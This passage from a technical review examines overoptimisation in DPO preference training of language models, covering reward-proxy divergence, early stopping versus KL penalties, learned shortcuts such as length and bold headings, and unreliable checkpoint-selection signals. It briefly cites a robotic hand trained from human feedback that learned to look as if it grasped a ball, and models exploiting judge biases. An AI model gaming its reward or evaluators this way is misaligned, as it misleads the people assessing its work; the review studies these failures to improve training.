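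This makes the curve fairly flat near the top. A run that stops at half the ideal KL divergence gets 95% of the possible gain, and one that stops at twice the ideal gets 92%. With larger errors, stopping late loses much more of the gain than stopping early. A run that stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence gets 85% of the gain, while one that stops at four times the ideal gets only 61%. At about 7.4 times the ideal, no gain is left.

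The data don't establish how steeply quality declines after the peak. The formula had half the typical error of a parabola in KL divergence, but a parabola in d fitted about as well as the formula. A parabola in d that starts from zero gain would lose the entire gain at four times the ideal KL divergence. Both curves are flat near their peaks, so moderate errors in stopping would lose little quality under either, but the loss from a serious overrun depends on which curve is right.

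With the same values of β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the two larger models, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The larger models scored far better. Some of the small model's disadvantage may come from moving further from its starting point under the same settings. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. The trend is encouraging for larger models, but it covers only a sevenfold range of sizes, and Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to extend it.

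### Three epochs on chat data

Tunstall and colleagues found no such early peak when they trained Zephyr. Their best model on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 scores out of 10, came from three epochs of DPO. After only one epoch, the model had ranked every training pair correctly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting and expected to damage its responses.

| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
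|---|---|---|
| One supervised epoch | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| One supervised epoch, then one DPO epoch | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| Final Zephyr model, with three DPO epochs | 7.34 | 90.60% |

AlpacaEval here measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The first DPO epoch barely changed that win rate, but the three-epoch model scored 4.5 points higher than the one-epoch model. This difference is nearly three times its standard error, given standard errors of 1.03 and 1.22 points for the two results. On both benchmarks, a substantial part of the improvement came after the model had classified its training pairs perfectly.

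Perfect accuracy requires only that every margin be positive, so further updates can still widen the margins and change how the model writes.

The benefit of extra DPO epochs depended on the starting model. Tunstall and colleagues found that longer DPO training lowered performance when the supervised stage had lasted more than one epoch. The preference pairs and the loss were the same, so the safe amount of preference training can't depend on the preference data alone.

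Zephyr's developers tried at most three epochs, so response quality could have peaked later. Barla and colleagues trained for longer on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's preference dataset. They used four models, including one with 34 billion parameters, and started two of the smaller ones from the Zephyr team's published supervised checkpoints. For all four, DPO's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply.

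This explains much of the apparent conflict. Zephyr's training may have stopped before or near the peak in response quality. The peak may fall at a different epoch in each project, because it also depends on the learning rate, batch size and β. The 34-billion-parameter result also shows that overoptimisation happens in models larger than the small ones in the Reddit experiment, but it doesn't show whether the peak comes later as models grow.

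### Different peaks for different tasks

Extra epochs repeat the same labels, so a later decline might still come from memorisation. The Olmo 3 experiments avoid this problem by training each run for one epoch and varying the number of preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs without a judge, treating a response from Qwen3 32B as chosen and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. They then plotted benchmark scores against the number of pairs.

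Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose with more training data up to around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs. Beyond that, more data lowered the scores or didn't help. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still improving when the other two began to drop. At the final models' batch size of 128, 75,000 to 100,000 pairs take roughly 590 to 780 steps.

Fresh data, the usual remedy for overfitting, coincided with lower scores here. This suggests that the amount of optimisation or some consistent feature of the pairs caused the decline. Ettinger and colleagues mention that early experiments with pairs judged by GPT showed similar trends, so the result does not seem to depend entirely on pairing a large model with a small one.

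Response length may be one reason for the different peaks. Without filtering, the chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones, by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs. Training on such pairs makes a model write more. Ettinger and colleagues report that longer responses raise scores on AIME, where a model can use the extra text to work through a problem, while excessive length makes ordinary answers less useful. This would explain why AIME scores kept improving, but the curves alone can't confirm it.

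The final 7B Instruct model trained on about 260,000 pairs, so the earlier peak at 75,000 to 100,000 was not a general limit. The larger set combined several sources and included filters on length. This new mixture and a new learning rate required another search for the best amount of data. A single checkpoint still had to serve every task, so if chat quality peaks before mathematics does, any stopping point loses some performance on at least one of them.

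### Why the loss can improve while quality falls

Because the margin is purely relative, the DPO loss doesn't depend on the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is chosen, B is rejected, and C never appears in the data. The table compares two ways of training the same reference model.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
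|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.693 |
| First trained model | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.394 | 0.489 |
| Second trained model | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.9697 | 0.489 |

Both trained models make A a hundred times as probable as B, so they have the same margin, and their loss has improved to the same value. The first model usually gives the preferred answer, but if C is a bad answer, the second model gives a bad answer 97% of the time.

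Rafailov and colleagues offer a starker case, in which two of the three responses have conflicting labels. One label prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A, so the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any model that keeps them equal reaches this minimum. The loss is therefore the same whether the model gives A and B a probability of one half each or gives nearly all the probability to C and equal, vanishingly small amounts to A and B.

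The table shows that the same freedom exists without conflicting labels. In the example, though, training that started at the reference model would stay there, because the two opposing labels cancel at m = 0. The example therefore proves that the loss permits a complete move to an unseen response, but not that training would cause one.

Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree to see where training moves the probability. A model makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. They first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of the three, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

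With all three methods, a large part of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair, often to just a few of them. Under IPO and SLiC, the probability of the chosen sequence could also fall a long way. DPO sometimes kept substantial probability on the chosen sequence, but repeated runs with the same β distributed the rest differently. One would expect this if many distributions fit the pair equally well and chance decides among them.

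The tree doesn't measure quality, so it shows that probability moves but not that the move does harm. In a real language model, almost every good response is also absent from the data. A 40-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about one in a trillion, so users will almost never receive that exact text. Whether preference training succeeds therefore depends on whether probability moves to better or worse unseen responses.

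### Falling probability of chosen responses

The same reasoning explains a common and rather alarming observation, that DPO often lowers the probability of chosen responses along with rejected ones. In the Reddit experiment this was to be expected. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the reference model to write summaries like those in the dataset, so the chosen responses resembled its own output. If they follow its distribution exactly, the average change in their log-probability is

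average of log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. Any change in the model makes the divergence positive and must therefore lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The argument is weaker for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses. The reference model may initially give the chosen responses too little probability, and training could raise that probability.

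Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this fall and found that win rates again rose and then declined as the chosen responses became less probable. A developer who stopped training at the first sign of the fall would therefore have stopped too soon. But the plot can't show that the larger fall caused the later decline, because both grew as the model moved away from the reference model.

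They also suggest a token-level mechanism. A language model's scores for possible next tokens can be interpreted as estimates of the reward each token will eventually lead to. Fitting the estimate for one token then depends on the estimates for the tokens that might follow, including many that never appear in the data. When β is small, the highest of these estimates dominates, so a single mistakenly high estimate can have a large effect. This would explain why low values of β led to early peaks, but the experiments did not separate this mechanism from the effect of the larger KL divergence that low values also allow.

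### How missing data and shortcuts contribute

Barla and colleagues express the problem of unseen responses as a measure of how well the data cover a model's output:

C = Σ π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x)

Here π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and the full measure averages this sum across prompts. A model that always gives a response making up 1% of the data has C = 100. C is 10,000 if that response makes up 0.01% of the data, and infinite if it can't appear there at all. In such bounds, the number of pairs needed to guarantee a given quality grows in proportion to C.

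For DPO, the guarantee depends on the highest C of any model that training could produce, including models that favour responses the data hardly contain. A safer method would need good coverage only of the model it is meant to match. Barla and colleagues prove such a result for their method, PEPO, when the sets of possible prompts and responses are finite. PEPO trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability, so one model's overestimate has little effect.

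PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off in experiments with two models in the ensemble for the 7-billion-parameter cases and three for Llama. This supports the idea that DPO declines by moving towards responses that it overrates by accident. However, some of the apparent stability may come from less training. With three models in the ensemble, each trains on only a third of the pairs, so at the same batch size it takes a third as many steps per epoch.

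A model can also learn the wrong lesson from responses that the data cover well. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied pairs in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Any difference in style between the two then helps to predict the labels. If the first model uses a certain kind of formatting with probability p_c and the second with probability p_r, a guess based on that formatting alone is right with probability

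½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

When 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones contain bold type, for example, bold type alone identifies the label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this bias. In one extreme case, a simple classifier using only style features perfectly separated the chosen and rejected answers to mathematics problems.

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from an existing dataset and regenerated the responses with such pairs of models. The original data used many models and a judge. Compared with that data, the new pairs led to larger margins and about 27% higher accuracy during training, but worse benchmark scores. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 percentage points on average from the original data but lost 0.14 from the single-pair datasets. The trained models had learned to tell the two models' responses apart without becoming correspondingly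 more useful.

Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved average results for three of the four models tested. This is consistent with stylistic shortcuts being a cause, though the change may also have affected how much the responses differed in quality. The experiments compare models at the end of training, so they show that some data produce a larger gap between loss and quality, but not when the gap opens. Length is another stylistic shortcut, but adjusting for it did not remove the hump in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

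### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in nearly everything that might move the peak:

| Source | Origin of the labels | Measure of quality | Pairs processed at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, low β | People | GPT-4 Turbo, on summaries | About 23,000 |
| Tunstall and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4, on chat questions | 192,000, the most they tried |
| Barla and colleagues | GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | A few epochs of UltraFeedback |
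| Ettinger and colleagues | Larger model's response chosen | AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Larger model's response chosen | AIME 2024 | More than on the other two benchmarks |

The learning rate doesn't explain why Zephyr peaked later than the Reddit models. Both projects used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but Zephyr took about 6,000 steps in three epochs, while the whole Reddit run took about 720. Multiplying steps by peak rate gives a total about eight times as large for Zephyr. If that total alone determined when response quality peaked, Zephyr should have started to decline long before the end of its first epoch.

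β explains more. The earliest peaks in the Reddit experiment occurred at low values, and Rafailov and colleagues tested this directly by changing β while keeping the data and learning rate fixed. They also tested model size, and Tunstall and colleagues tested the length of the supervised stage. Ettinger and colleagues held the training data fixed and found different peaks on different benchmarks. These comparisons within a single project are stronger evidence than comparisons between projects, where many things change at once.

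The learning rate may still matter within a project. Researchers often tune it separately. For example, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ and β values of 5 and 10 in its experiments with different kinds of pairs. Such searches, like the one behind Olmo 3, find a good final model, but researchers would need to plot response quality against dataset size at each learning rate to show how the peak moves.

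The choice of evaluator could also make the peak appear later. GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's training pairs and then marked its answers, so a model that learned GPT-4's quirks could keep scoring higher without becoming more useful to people. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models trained on its output, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Barla and colleagues still found a decline when they used GPT-4's labels and an automatic judge, so scores do not always keep rising in such a setup. None of these studies scored the same series of checkpoints with both the labelling model and independent human judges, so the size of the effect is unknown.

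## Whether early stopping is a form of regularisation

Stopping a run near the peak in response quality produces a better model than continuing past it, but this doesn't explain why stopping works or show whether it would work equally well with different labels. The usual theoretical defence is that early stopping is a form of regularisation, which means restricting how closely a model fits its training data so that it performs better on new data. Early stopping does this by limiting how long the optimiser runs, without changing the loss, whereas an explicit regulariser adds a penalty to the loss, for example on the size of the parameters.

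The case for treating early stopping as a form of regularisation is strongest in linear regression. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that stopping early is almost as good as a standard penalty there. The paper traces the practice to work on inverse problems in the 1970s and on neural networks in 1989.

### A close match in linear regression

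Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight can be considered separately. Let λ be the variance of one feature and ŵ the weight that fits the training data best. Under gradient flow from a weight of zero,

dw/dt = λ · (ŵ − w), so w(t) = (1 − e^(−λt)) · ŵ

Ridge regression instead trains to the end with an added penalty of p · w². Its solution is λ/(λ + p) · ŵ. Setting p = 1/t makes the two methods comparable:

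| λt | Share of ŵ learned by time t, 1 − e^(−λt) | Share of ŵ kept by ridge, λ/(λ + 1/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

Both methods shrink the weights of low-variance features most. This is useful because random errors in the labels disturb those weights most. If the errors have variance σ² and there are n examples, the variance of ŵ is v = σ²/(nλ).

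Ali and colleagues also show that the stopped weights exactly minimise a penalised squared error. The penalty coefficient, λ/(e^(λt) − 1), varies by feature, whereas ridge uses the same coefficient for all of them. Early stopping is therefore a form of regularisation in linear regression.

To compare the methods' accuracy, they use the risk, or expected squared error of the weights. If the true weight is w₀, one feature contributes

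w₀² · e^(−2λt) + v · (1 − e^(−λt))²

The first term is the signal the run has not yet learned, which falls with time, and the second is the noise it has learned, which rises. With w₀ = 1, λ = 1 and v = 0.25, the risk is lowest at t = log 5 ≈ 1.6, where it is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for unlimited training. Early stopping here compensates for a shortage of data, since a hundred times as much data would move the best stopping time to about 6 and reduce the benefit of stopping from 20% to about 0.25%.

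Ali and colleagues prove that the risk of stopping at any time t is at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge regression with p = 1/t. Early stopping never leaves more signal unlearned than ridge does, because e^(−λt) is never more than 1/(1 + λt). It keeps at most 1.2985 times the share of ŵ that ridge keeps, so its noise term is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The result holds without assumptions about the features and for datasets of any size.

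A tighter bound applies when the true weights are random, with no favoured direction, and each method uses its best setting. The average risk of early stopping is then between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest risks of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

These guarantees assume that each label equals the true weighted sum plus an error with mean zero.

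### How much carries over to DPO

DPO uses a logistic loss, but near a margin of zero that loss resembles a squared error:

log(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ (m − 2)²/8 + 0.19

At m = 1, the approximation gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. Early in a run, DPO therefore behaves roughly like a regression with a target of 2 for every margin. If the margins are also linear in the change in the parameters, as Sasaki and Sato assume, the ridge comparison applies approximately to the first part of a run with plain gradient descent. The comparison fails later in the run, when the margins are larger. At m = 4, the approximation gives 0.69, while the true loss is 0.02.

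On separable data, Soudry and colleagues' theorem gives the direction the weights approach as training continues indefinitely. A standard result shows that penalised logistic regression approaches the same direction as its penalty shrinks to zero. Early stopping and a penalty therefore match at the start and in the limit.

Practical runs end between the two, where the bound for linear regression doesn't apply. Ali and colleagues leave logistic regression to future work. They mention a result by Suggala and colleagues for strongly convex losses, whose curvature stays above a fixed positive level. The logistic loss is not strongly convex, because it flattens as the margin grows.

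The proofs also treat the features as fixed, whereas a large network changes its features as it learns. They rely on the fact that plain gradient descent learns low-variance features slowly, but Adam rescales its updates and may speed up learning of the same features that early stopping is supposed to hold back. None of these theorems shows that stopping a DPO run early on a large language model is equivalent to a known penalty.

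The statistical theory of DPO that Wills and colleagues published in October 2026 doesn't fill this gap. They bound how far a trained model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by a sum of four terms:

approximation error + structural error + finite-sample error + optimisation error

The approximation error comes from a network too small to represent the best scores. The structural error comes from preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The finite-sample error comes from the limited number of pairs. The optimisation error is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum when the run ends.

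In this bound, early stopping increases the optimisation error and reduces none of the other terms. Wills and colleagues control the finite-sample error by clipping the scores to a fixed range, and they assume that no preference is certain. The bound doesn't prove that stopping early is useless, because it has to hold for every model the network could represent. A bound limited to the models that a short run can reach might be tighter, but Wills and colleagues do not derive one.

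### Early stopping compared with a KL penalty

An experiment with language models supports the defence more directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model, held out a tenth of them and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimised language models against the proxies and measured the results with the gold model.

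One set of runs varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence from the initial model, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. The stronger penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, so its effect on that score resembled that of early stopping.

Stopping a run early may therefore be a good substitute for a penalty. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm also discourages large steps away from the most recent version of the model, even when the explicit penalty is zero. The result may not transfer to DPO, because DPO doesn't apply its KL penalty to the model's own responses during training.

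Their analysis also suggests that random error is not enough to explain why quality eventually falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. If optimisation raises the proxy score by one point, the true score rises on average by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the true score and the noise have equal variances, half of every gain is a gain in the true score. This kind of noise wastes some of the optimisation, but the true score never falls, so there is no reason to stop. Linear regression is different because squared error penalises a weight for being too large.

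Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Early stopping can prevent this if it ends the run before answers grow that long.

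### A safe training time that depends on the unknown answer

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proves that stopping at the right time improves a model in a setting closer to preference training. A student and two teachers are all logistic classifiers. Both teachers label the same inputs, and training moves the student towards the more accurate teacher's labels and away from the other's. Even if both teachers are worse than the student, training on the difference between them can make the student more accurate.

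The theorem measures each model by the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the true ones. Call this α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. The early effect of training depends on

κ = (α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s

where s is the overlap between the student's errors and the errors in the difference between the teachers. If κ is positive and the model has enough parameters, the student improves with high probability after a number of steps proportional to κ.

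The training time therefore depends on the true parameters, which nobody can observe. The theorem proves that a good stopping time exists, but a developer can't calculate it. The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs and replaces DPO's loss with the plain difference between the two log-probabilities. The gradient of that loss doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so on average the student's parameters move in a straight line at a constant speed.

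The straight line makes it easy to calculate the effect of training too long. If a student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, with unrelated errors (so s = 0), the student's accuracy rises to 80.2%, returns to 80% after slightly more than twice the ideal training time, and eventually falls to 57%. It ends up worse than either teacher because it has moved almost entirely in the direction of their difference, which consists mostly of their errors.

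If the errors are correlated, there may be no good stopping time. In the same example, once the correlation between the student's errors and those in the teachers' difference exceeds about 0.16, κ becomes negative and accuracy falls from the first step. Random models in high dimensions rarely have errors that correlate this strongly, but language models that learned from similar text and similar judges might.

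### A guarantee that needs a bound on the error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that a developer could in principle apply. It covers decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. A strategy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Its total reward is a linear function of that point, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The paper measures the proxy reward's error as the angle between its direction and that of the true reward.

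Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy, it makes an angle of up to φ + θ with the true reward. The step is safe only if φ + θ is less than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. Here cos φ is the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement, as a fraction of the maximum possible in any direction. Training should stop when this fraction falls below sin θ, which is 17% for θ = 10° and 50% for θ = 30°.

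If the gain per unit of movement declines steadily, this rule finds the point on the optimiser's path with the best worst-case true reward. The guarantee requires only that θ be large enough to cover the proxy's error, whatever the source, so it can hold even if the proxy is wrong on average. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as optimising the proxy with no stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, the rule also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. It must prevent a fall for every true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops a run that would have continued to improve.

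Applying this to a language model would require measuring how the model moves through the space of all possible behaviour, which is too large to list. Samples could be used to approximate this movement, but the estimates may be noisy and require a lot of compute. The developer would also need a credible value of θ before training begins.

### Random error and biased labels

Preference labels can be wrong because of sampling error or systematic bias. Sampling error comes from accidental patterns in a finite dataset, so more data reduces it. Systematic bias remains however much data the same judges label, because they consistently reward something other than quality.

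Suppose judges shown two equally good responses choose the longer one 60% of the time. The log-odds in favour of the longer response are log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, but the correct value is zero. A model's estimate from 1,000 such pairs has a standard error of about 0.06. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.006, but the estimate is still centred near 0.41.

Gao and colleagues' experiment contains only errors that better modelling or more data could reduce, because the gold model is correct by definition. Training a proxy for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

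Wills and colleagues measure loss against the judges' own preferences, so a bias that all the judges share doesn't count as an error. In their theory, a model could reach the lowest possible loss by reproducing the bias perfectly.

Early stopping can still reduce the effect of a bias. If the labels exaggerate a real benefit and imply a weight of 1.5 where the correct weight is 1, the weight passes through its correct value during training, at λt = log 3 ≈ 1.1. But if the correct weight is zero, the best time to stop is before the first step. The same stopping time applies to every feature, and the labels alone don't show which weights are exaggerated.

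### When length comes before quality

An example with two features shows why the order of learning matters. Suppose the labels give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, although the correct weight on length is zero. The dataset is unlimited, so there is no sampling error, and the features are uncorrelated. Each weight follows the linear-regression formula. The feature learned first has λ = 4 and the other has λ = 1. The last column gives the share of the variation in the model's scores that length explains.

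| Learned first | Stopping time t | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Variation explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 89% |
| Length | 1 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 71% |
| Length | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Quality | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1% |
| Quality | 1 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 3% |
| Quality | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6% |

When the model learns quality first, stopping at t = 0.25 captures most of the benefit with little of the bias towards length. When it learns length first, stopping at the same time produces a model that mostly prefers longer answers. Compared with unlimited training, stopping early reduces the weight on length, but it reduces the weight on quality by a larger proportion.

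Ridge regression has the same weakness. With length learned first and p = 1/t, it gives weights of 0.20 and 0.25 at t = 0.25. Both methods favour whichever feature varies most in the data, which is not necessarily the one people value.

The evidence on real models is closer to the case in which length comes first. In their study of Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts from each DPO checkpoint and fitted the regression

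log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = γ · |y| + error

where |y| is the length of the response. They recorded R², the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length explains. Length explained much more in the model with 1 billion parameters than in those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move from its reference, relies more on simple features.

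This goes against the expectation that a model kept close to its reference will be less affected by shortcuts. However, a high R² doesn't mean the responses are especially long. In the example where length comes first, the share explained by length falls from 89% to 50% while the weight on length rises from 0.32 to 0.50. Rafailov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after the win rate stopped improving. A longer run may therefore rely relatively less on length and still produce longer answers.

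The regression isn't a clean test of stopping time, because the KL budget also depends on β. It also doesn't show that length is always the first feature a model learns. The result for larger models suggests that the order may change with capacity, or that larger models learn several features at once.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports a separate experiment that used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, far more than the two or three in the training data. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average after training was 6.1, so DPO training by itself did not cause the increase. The labels ranked three headings above two but did not indicate when to stop adding them.

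### The premise that fails

The regularisation argument depends on the labels being right on average. If they are, unlimited training on unlimited data would lead to the right model, and a short run gives up some of the signal to avoid fitting random errors. With biased labels, training approaches the wrong model. Stopping early then helps only if the model learns what people value before it learns what the judges mistakenly reward, and the ridge comparison does not ensure that order.

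Karwowski and colleagues' guarantee doesn't depend on this premise, but their bound θ has to include the bias. They suggest estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or by evaluating the true reward directly, for example through expert judgement. An estimate based on the amount of data would cover sampling error but miss a bias that all the judges share. Direct evaluation could reveal the bias if the experts don't share it.

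## How checkpoints are chosen and how reliable the signals are

Developers look for the right moment to stop a particular run by trial, because there is no theorem for calculating it. They save several checkpoints, score them and keep the best, which is called checkpoint selection. The checkpoints may come from one run or from several runs with different settings. A limit fixed before training, like the single epoch in *SP^2DPO*, avoids the risk of relying on a faulty score, but training continues even if the model gets worse halfway through.

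Many fixed limits nevertheless come from an earlier selection. Ettinger and colleagues set Olmo 3's training budgets by comparing benchmark scores across many runs, so anyone who copies those budgets also relies on those benchmarks.

Some scores are computed on preference pairs held out of training, without the model generating any text. They include the validation loss, the accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin), the average margin and the change in the probability of the chosen responses. Benchmarks test the model on fixed tasks, and a model judge or a person can compare its responses with another model's. These evaluations cost more to run but are usually closer to what a user would notice.

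### What validation loss measures

Suppose a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, and every margin has the same size s, positive for the correct pairs and negative for the rest. The validation loss is then

0.75 · log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.25 · log(1 + e^s)

The loss falls from 0.693 at a margin of s = 0 to 0.562 at s = 1.1, then climbs to 1.018 at s = 4, while accuracy stays at 75% throughout. The loss is lowest at s = 1.1 because that margin corresponds to 75% confidence, which matches the model's accuracy. At larger margins the model is overconfident about the labels, which greatly increases the loss on the pairs it gets wrong but doesn't necessarily make its responses worse.

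Barla and colleagues plotted validation loss and win rate together for their DPO runs on UltraFeedback. Higher losses coincided with better win rates, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss generally didn't have the highest win rate. In a 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues also found that neither loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted win rate.

A model can also be seriously damaged despite a low validation loss. Zhang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model collapsed even though they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Their work dates from 2026, so researchers still select checkpoints this way, and common software makes it easy. Hugging Face's Trainer, on which its preference-training library TRL is built, can restore the best checkpoint after a run, and it selects that checkpoint by loss unless the user names another measure.

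### A grid of settings at five model sizes

Mahadik and colleagues tested these signals on a much larger scale in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026). They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then one epoch of DPO on 258,622 pairs from the Olmo 3 project. At each size, they trained versions with 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β, nine of which were the same at every size.

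They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges written responses. The other seven, which they call static, have fixed scoring rules and cover areas such as science, mathematics and instruction following.

One chat benchmark produces an Elo rating, the scale that chess players use. A lead of d points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

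At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings of learning rate and β differed by about 295 points, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO added 176 points to the supervised model, a win rate of 73.3%, but the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO.

Validation loss was little help in choosing checkpoints. Mahadik and colleagues measured the rank correlation between low loss and quality, which is 1 if the two put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Across all sizes, the correlation was 0.10 for the static benchmarks, 0.18 for the chat benchmarks and 0.14 for all eleven combined.

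Picking the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. Regret is 0 for the best available setting and 1 for the worst, so a random pick would average 0.5 if the scores were spread evenly between them. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on the chat benchmarks.

The table gives more detail by size. Its first three correlation columns use all eleven benchmarks, and the last uses only the chat benchmarks.

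| Model size | Low validation loss and final quality, β fixed | Training accuracy and final quality, β fixed | Ranking after 30% of training and final ranking | Rankings by two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The first two columns compare learning rates at a fixed β, because β multiplies the margin and so changes the loss directly. Validation loss was unreliable even with β fixed. Accuracy on the training pairs, which doesn't change when β multiplies the margins, ranked the settings almost perfectly in the two smallest models but was not useful in the larger ones. Each comparison involves only a few learning rates, so the individual values are rough.

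Validation loss did better in a preliminary search that covered values of β up to 1. The lowest-loss setting had an average regret of 0.16 on the static benchmarks and 0.39 on the chat benchmarks. At 1.7 billion parameters, however, that setting ranked 16th of 18 on the chat benchmarks. The starting models also differed from those in the main experiment, so the two sets of results are only loosely comparable. Validation loss may help rule out very bad settings in a wide search without identifying the best ones.

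All these results compare finished models that had different settings, while Barla and colleagues' curves follow single runs over time. Together, the two papers cover using validation loss both to choose settings and to choose a checkpoint within a run.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

The chat benchmarks ranked the settings more consistently than the static ones. The average correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for pairs of static benchmarks. The static benchmarks test different abilities, and a setting that helps one may harm another, so their low agreement doesn't make them invalid.

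The best peak learning rate can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether it is chosen by static or chat benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the static average was best at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the chat average at 4 × 10⁻⁷. These were the highest and lowest rates tested at that size, so the true optima may be even further apart.

Five of the seven static benchmarks only compare the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made answers. The model's own writing could therefore get worse while these scores stayed the same.

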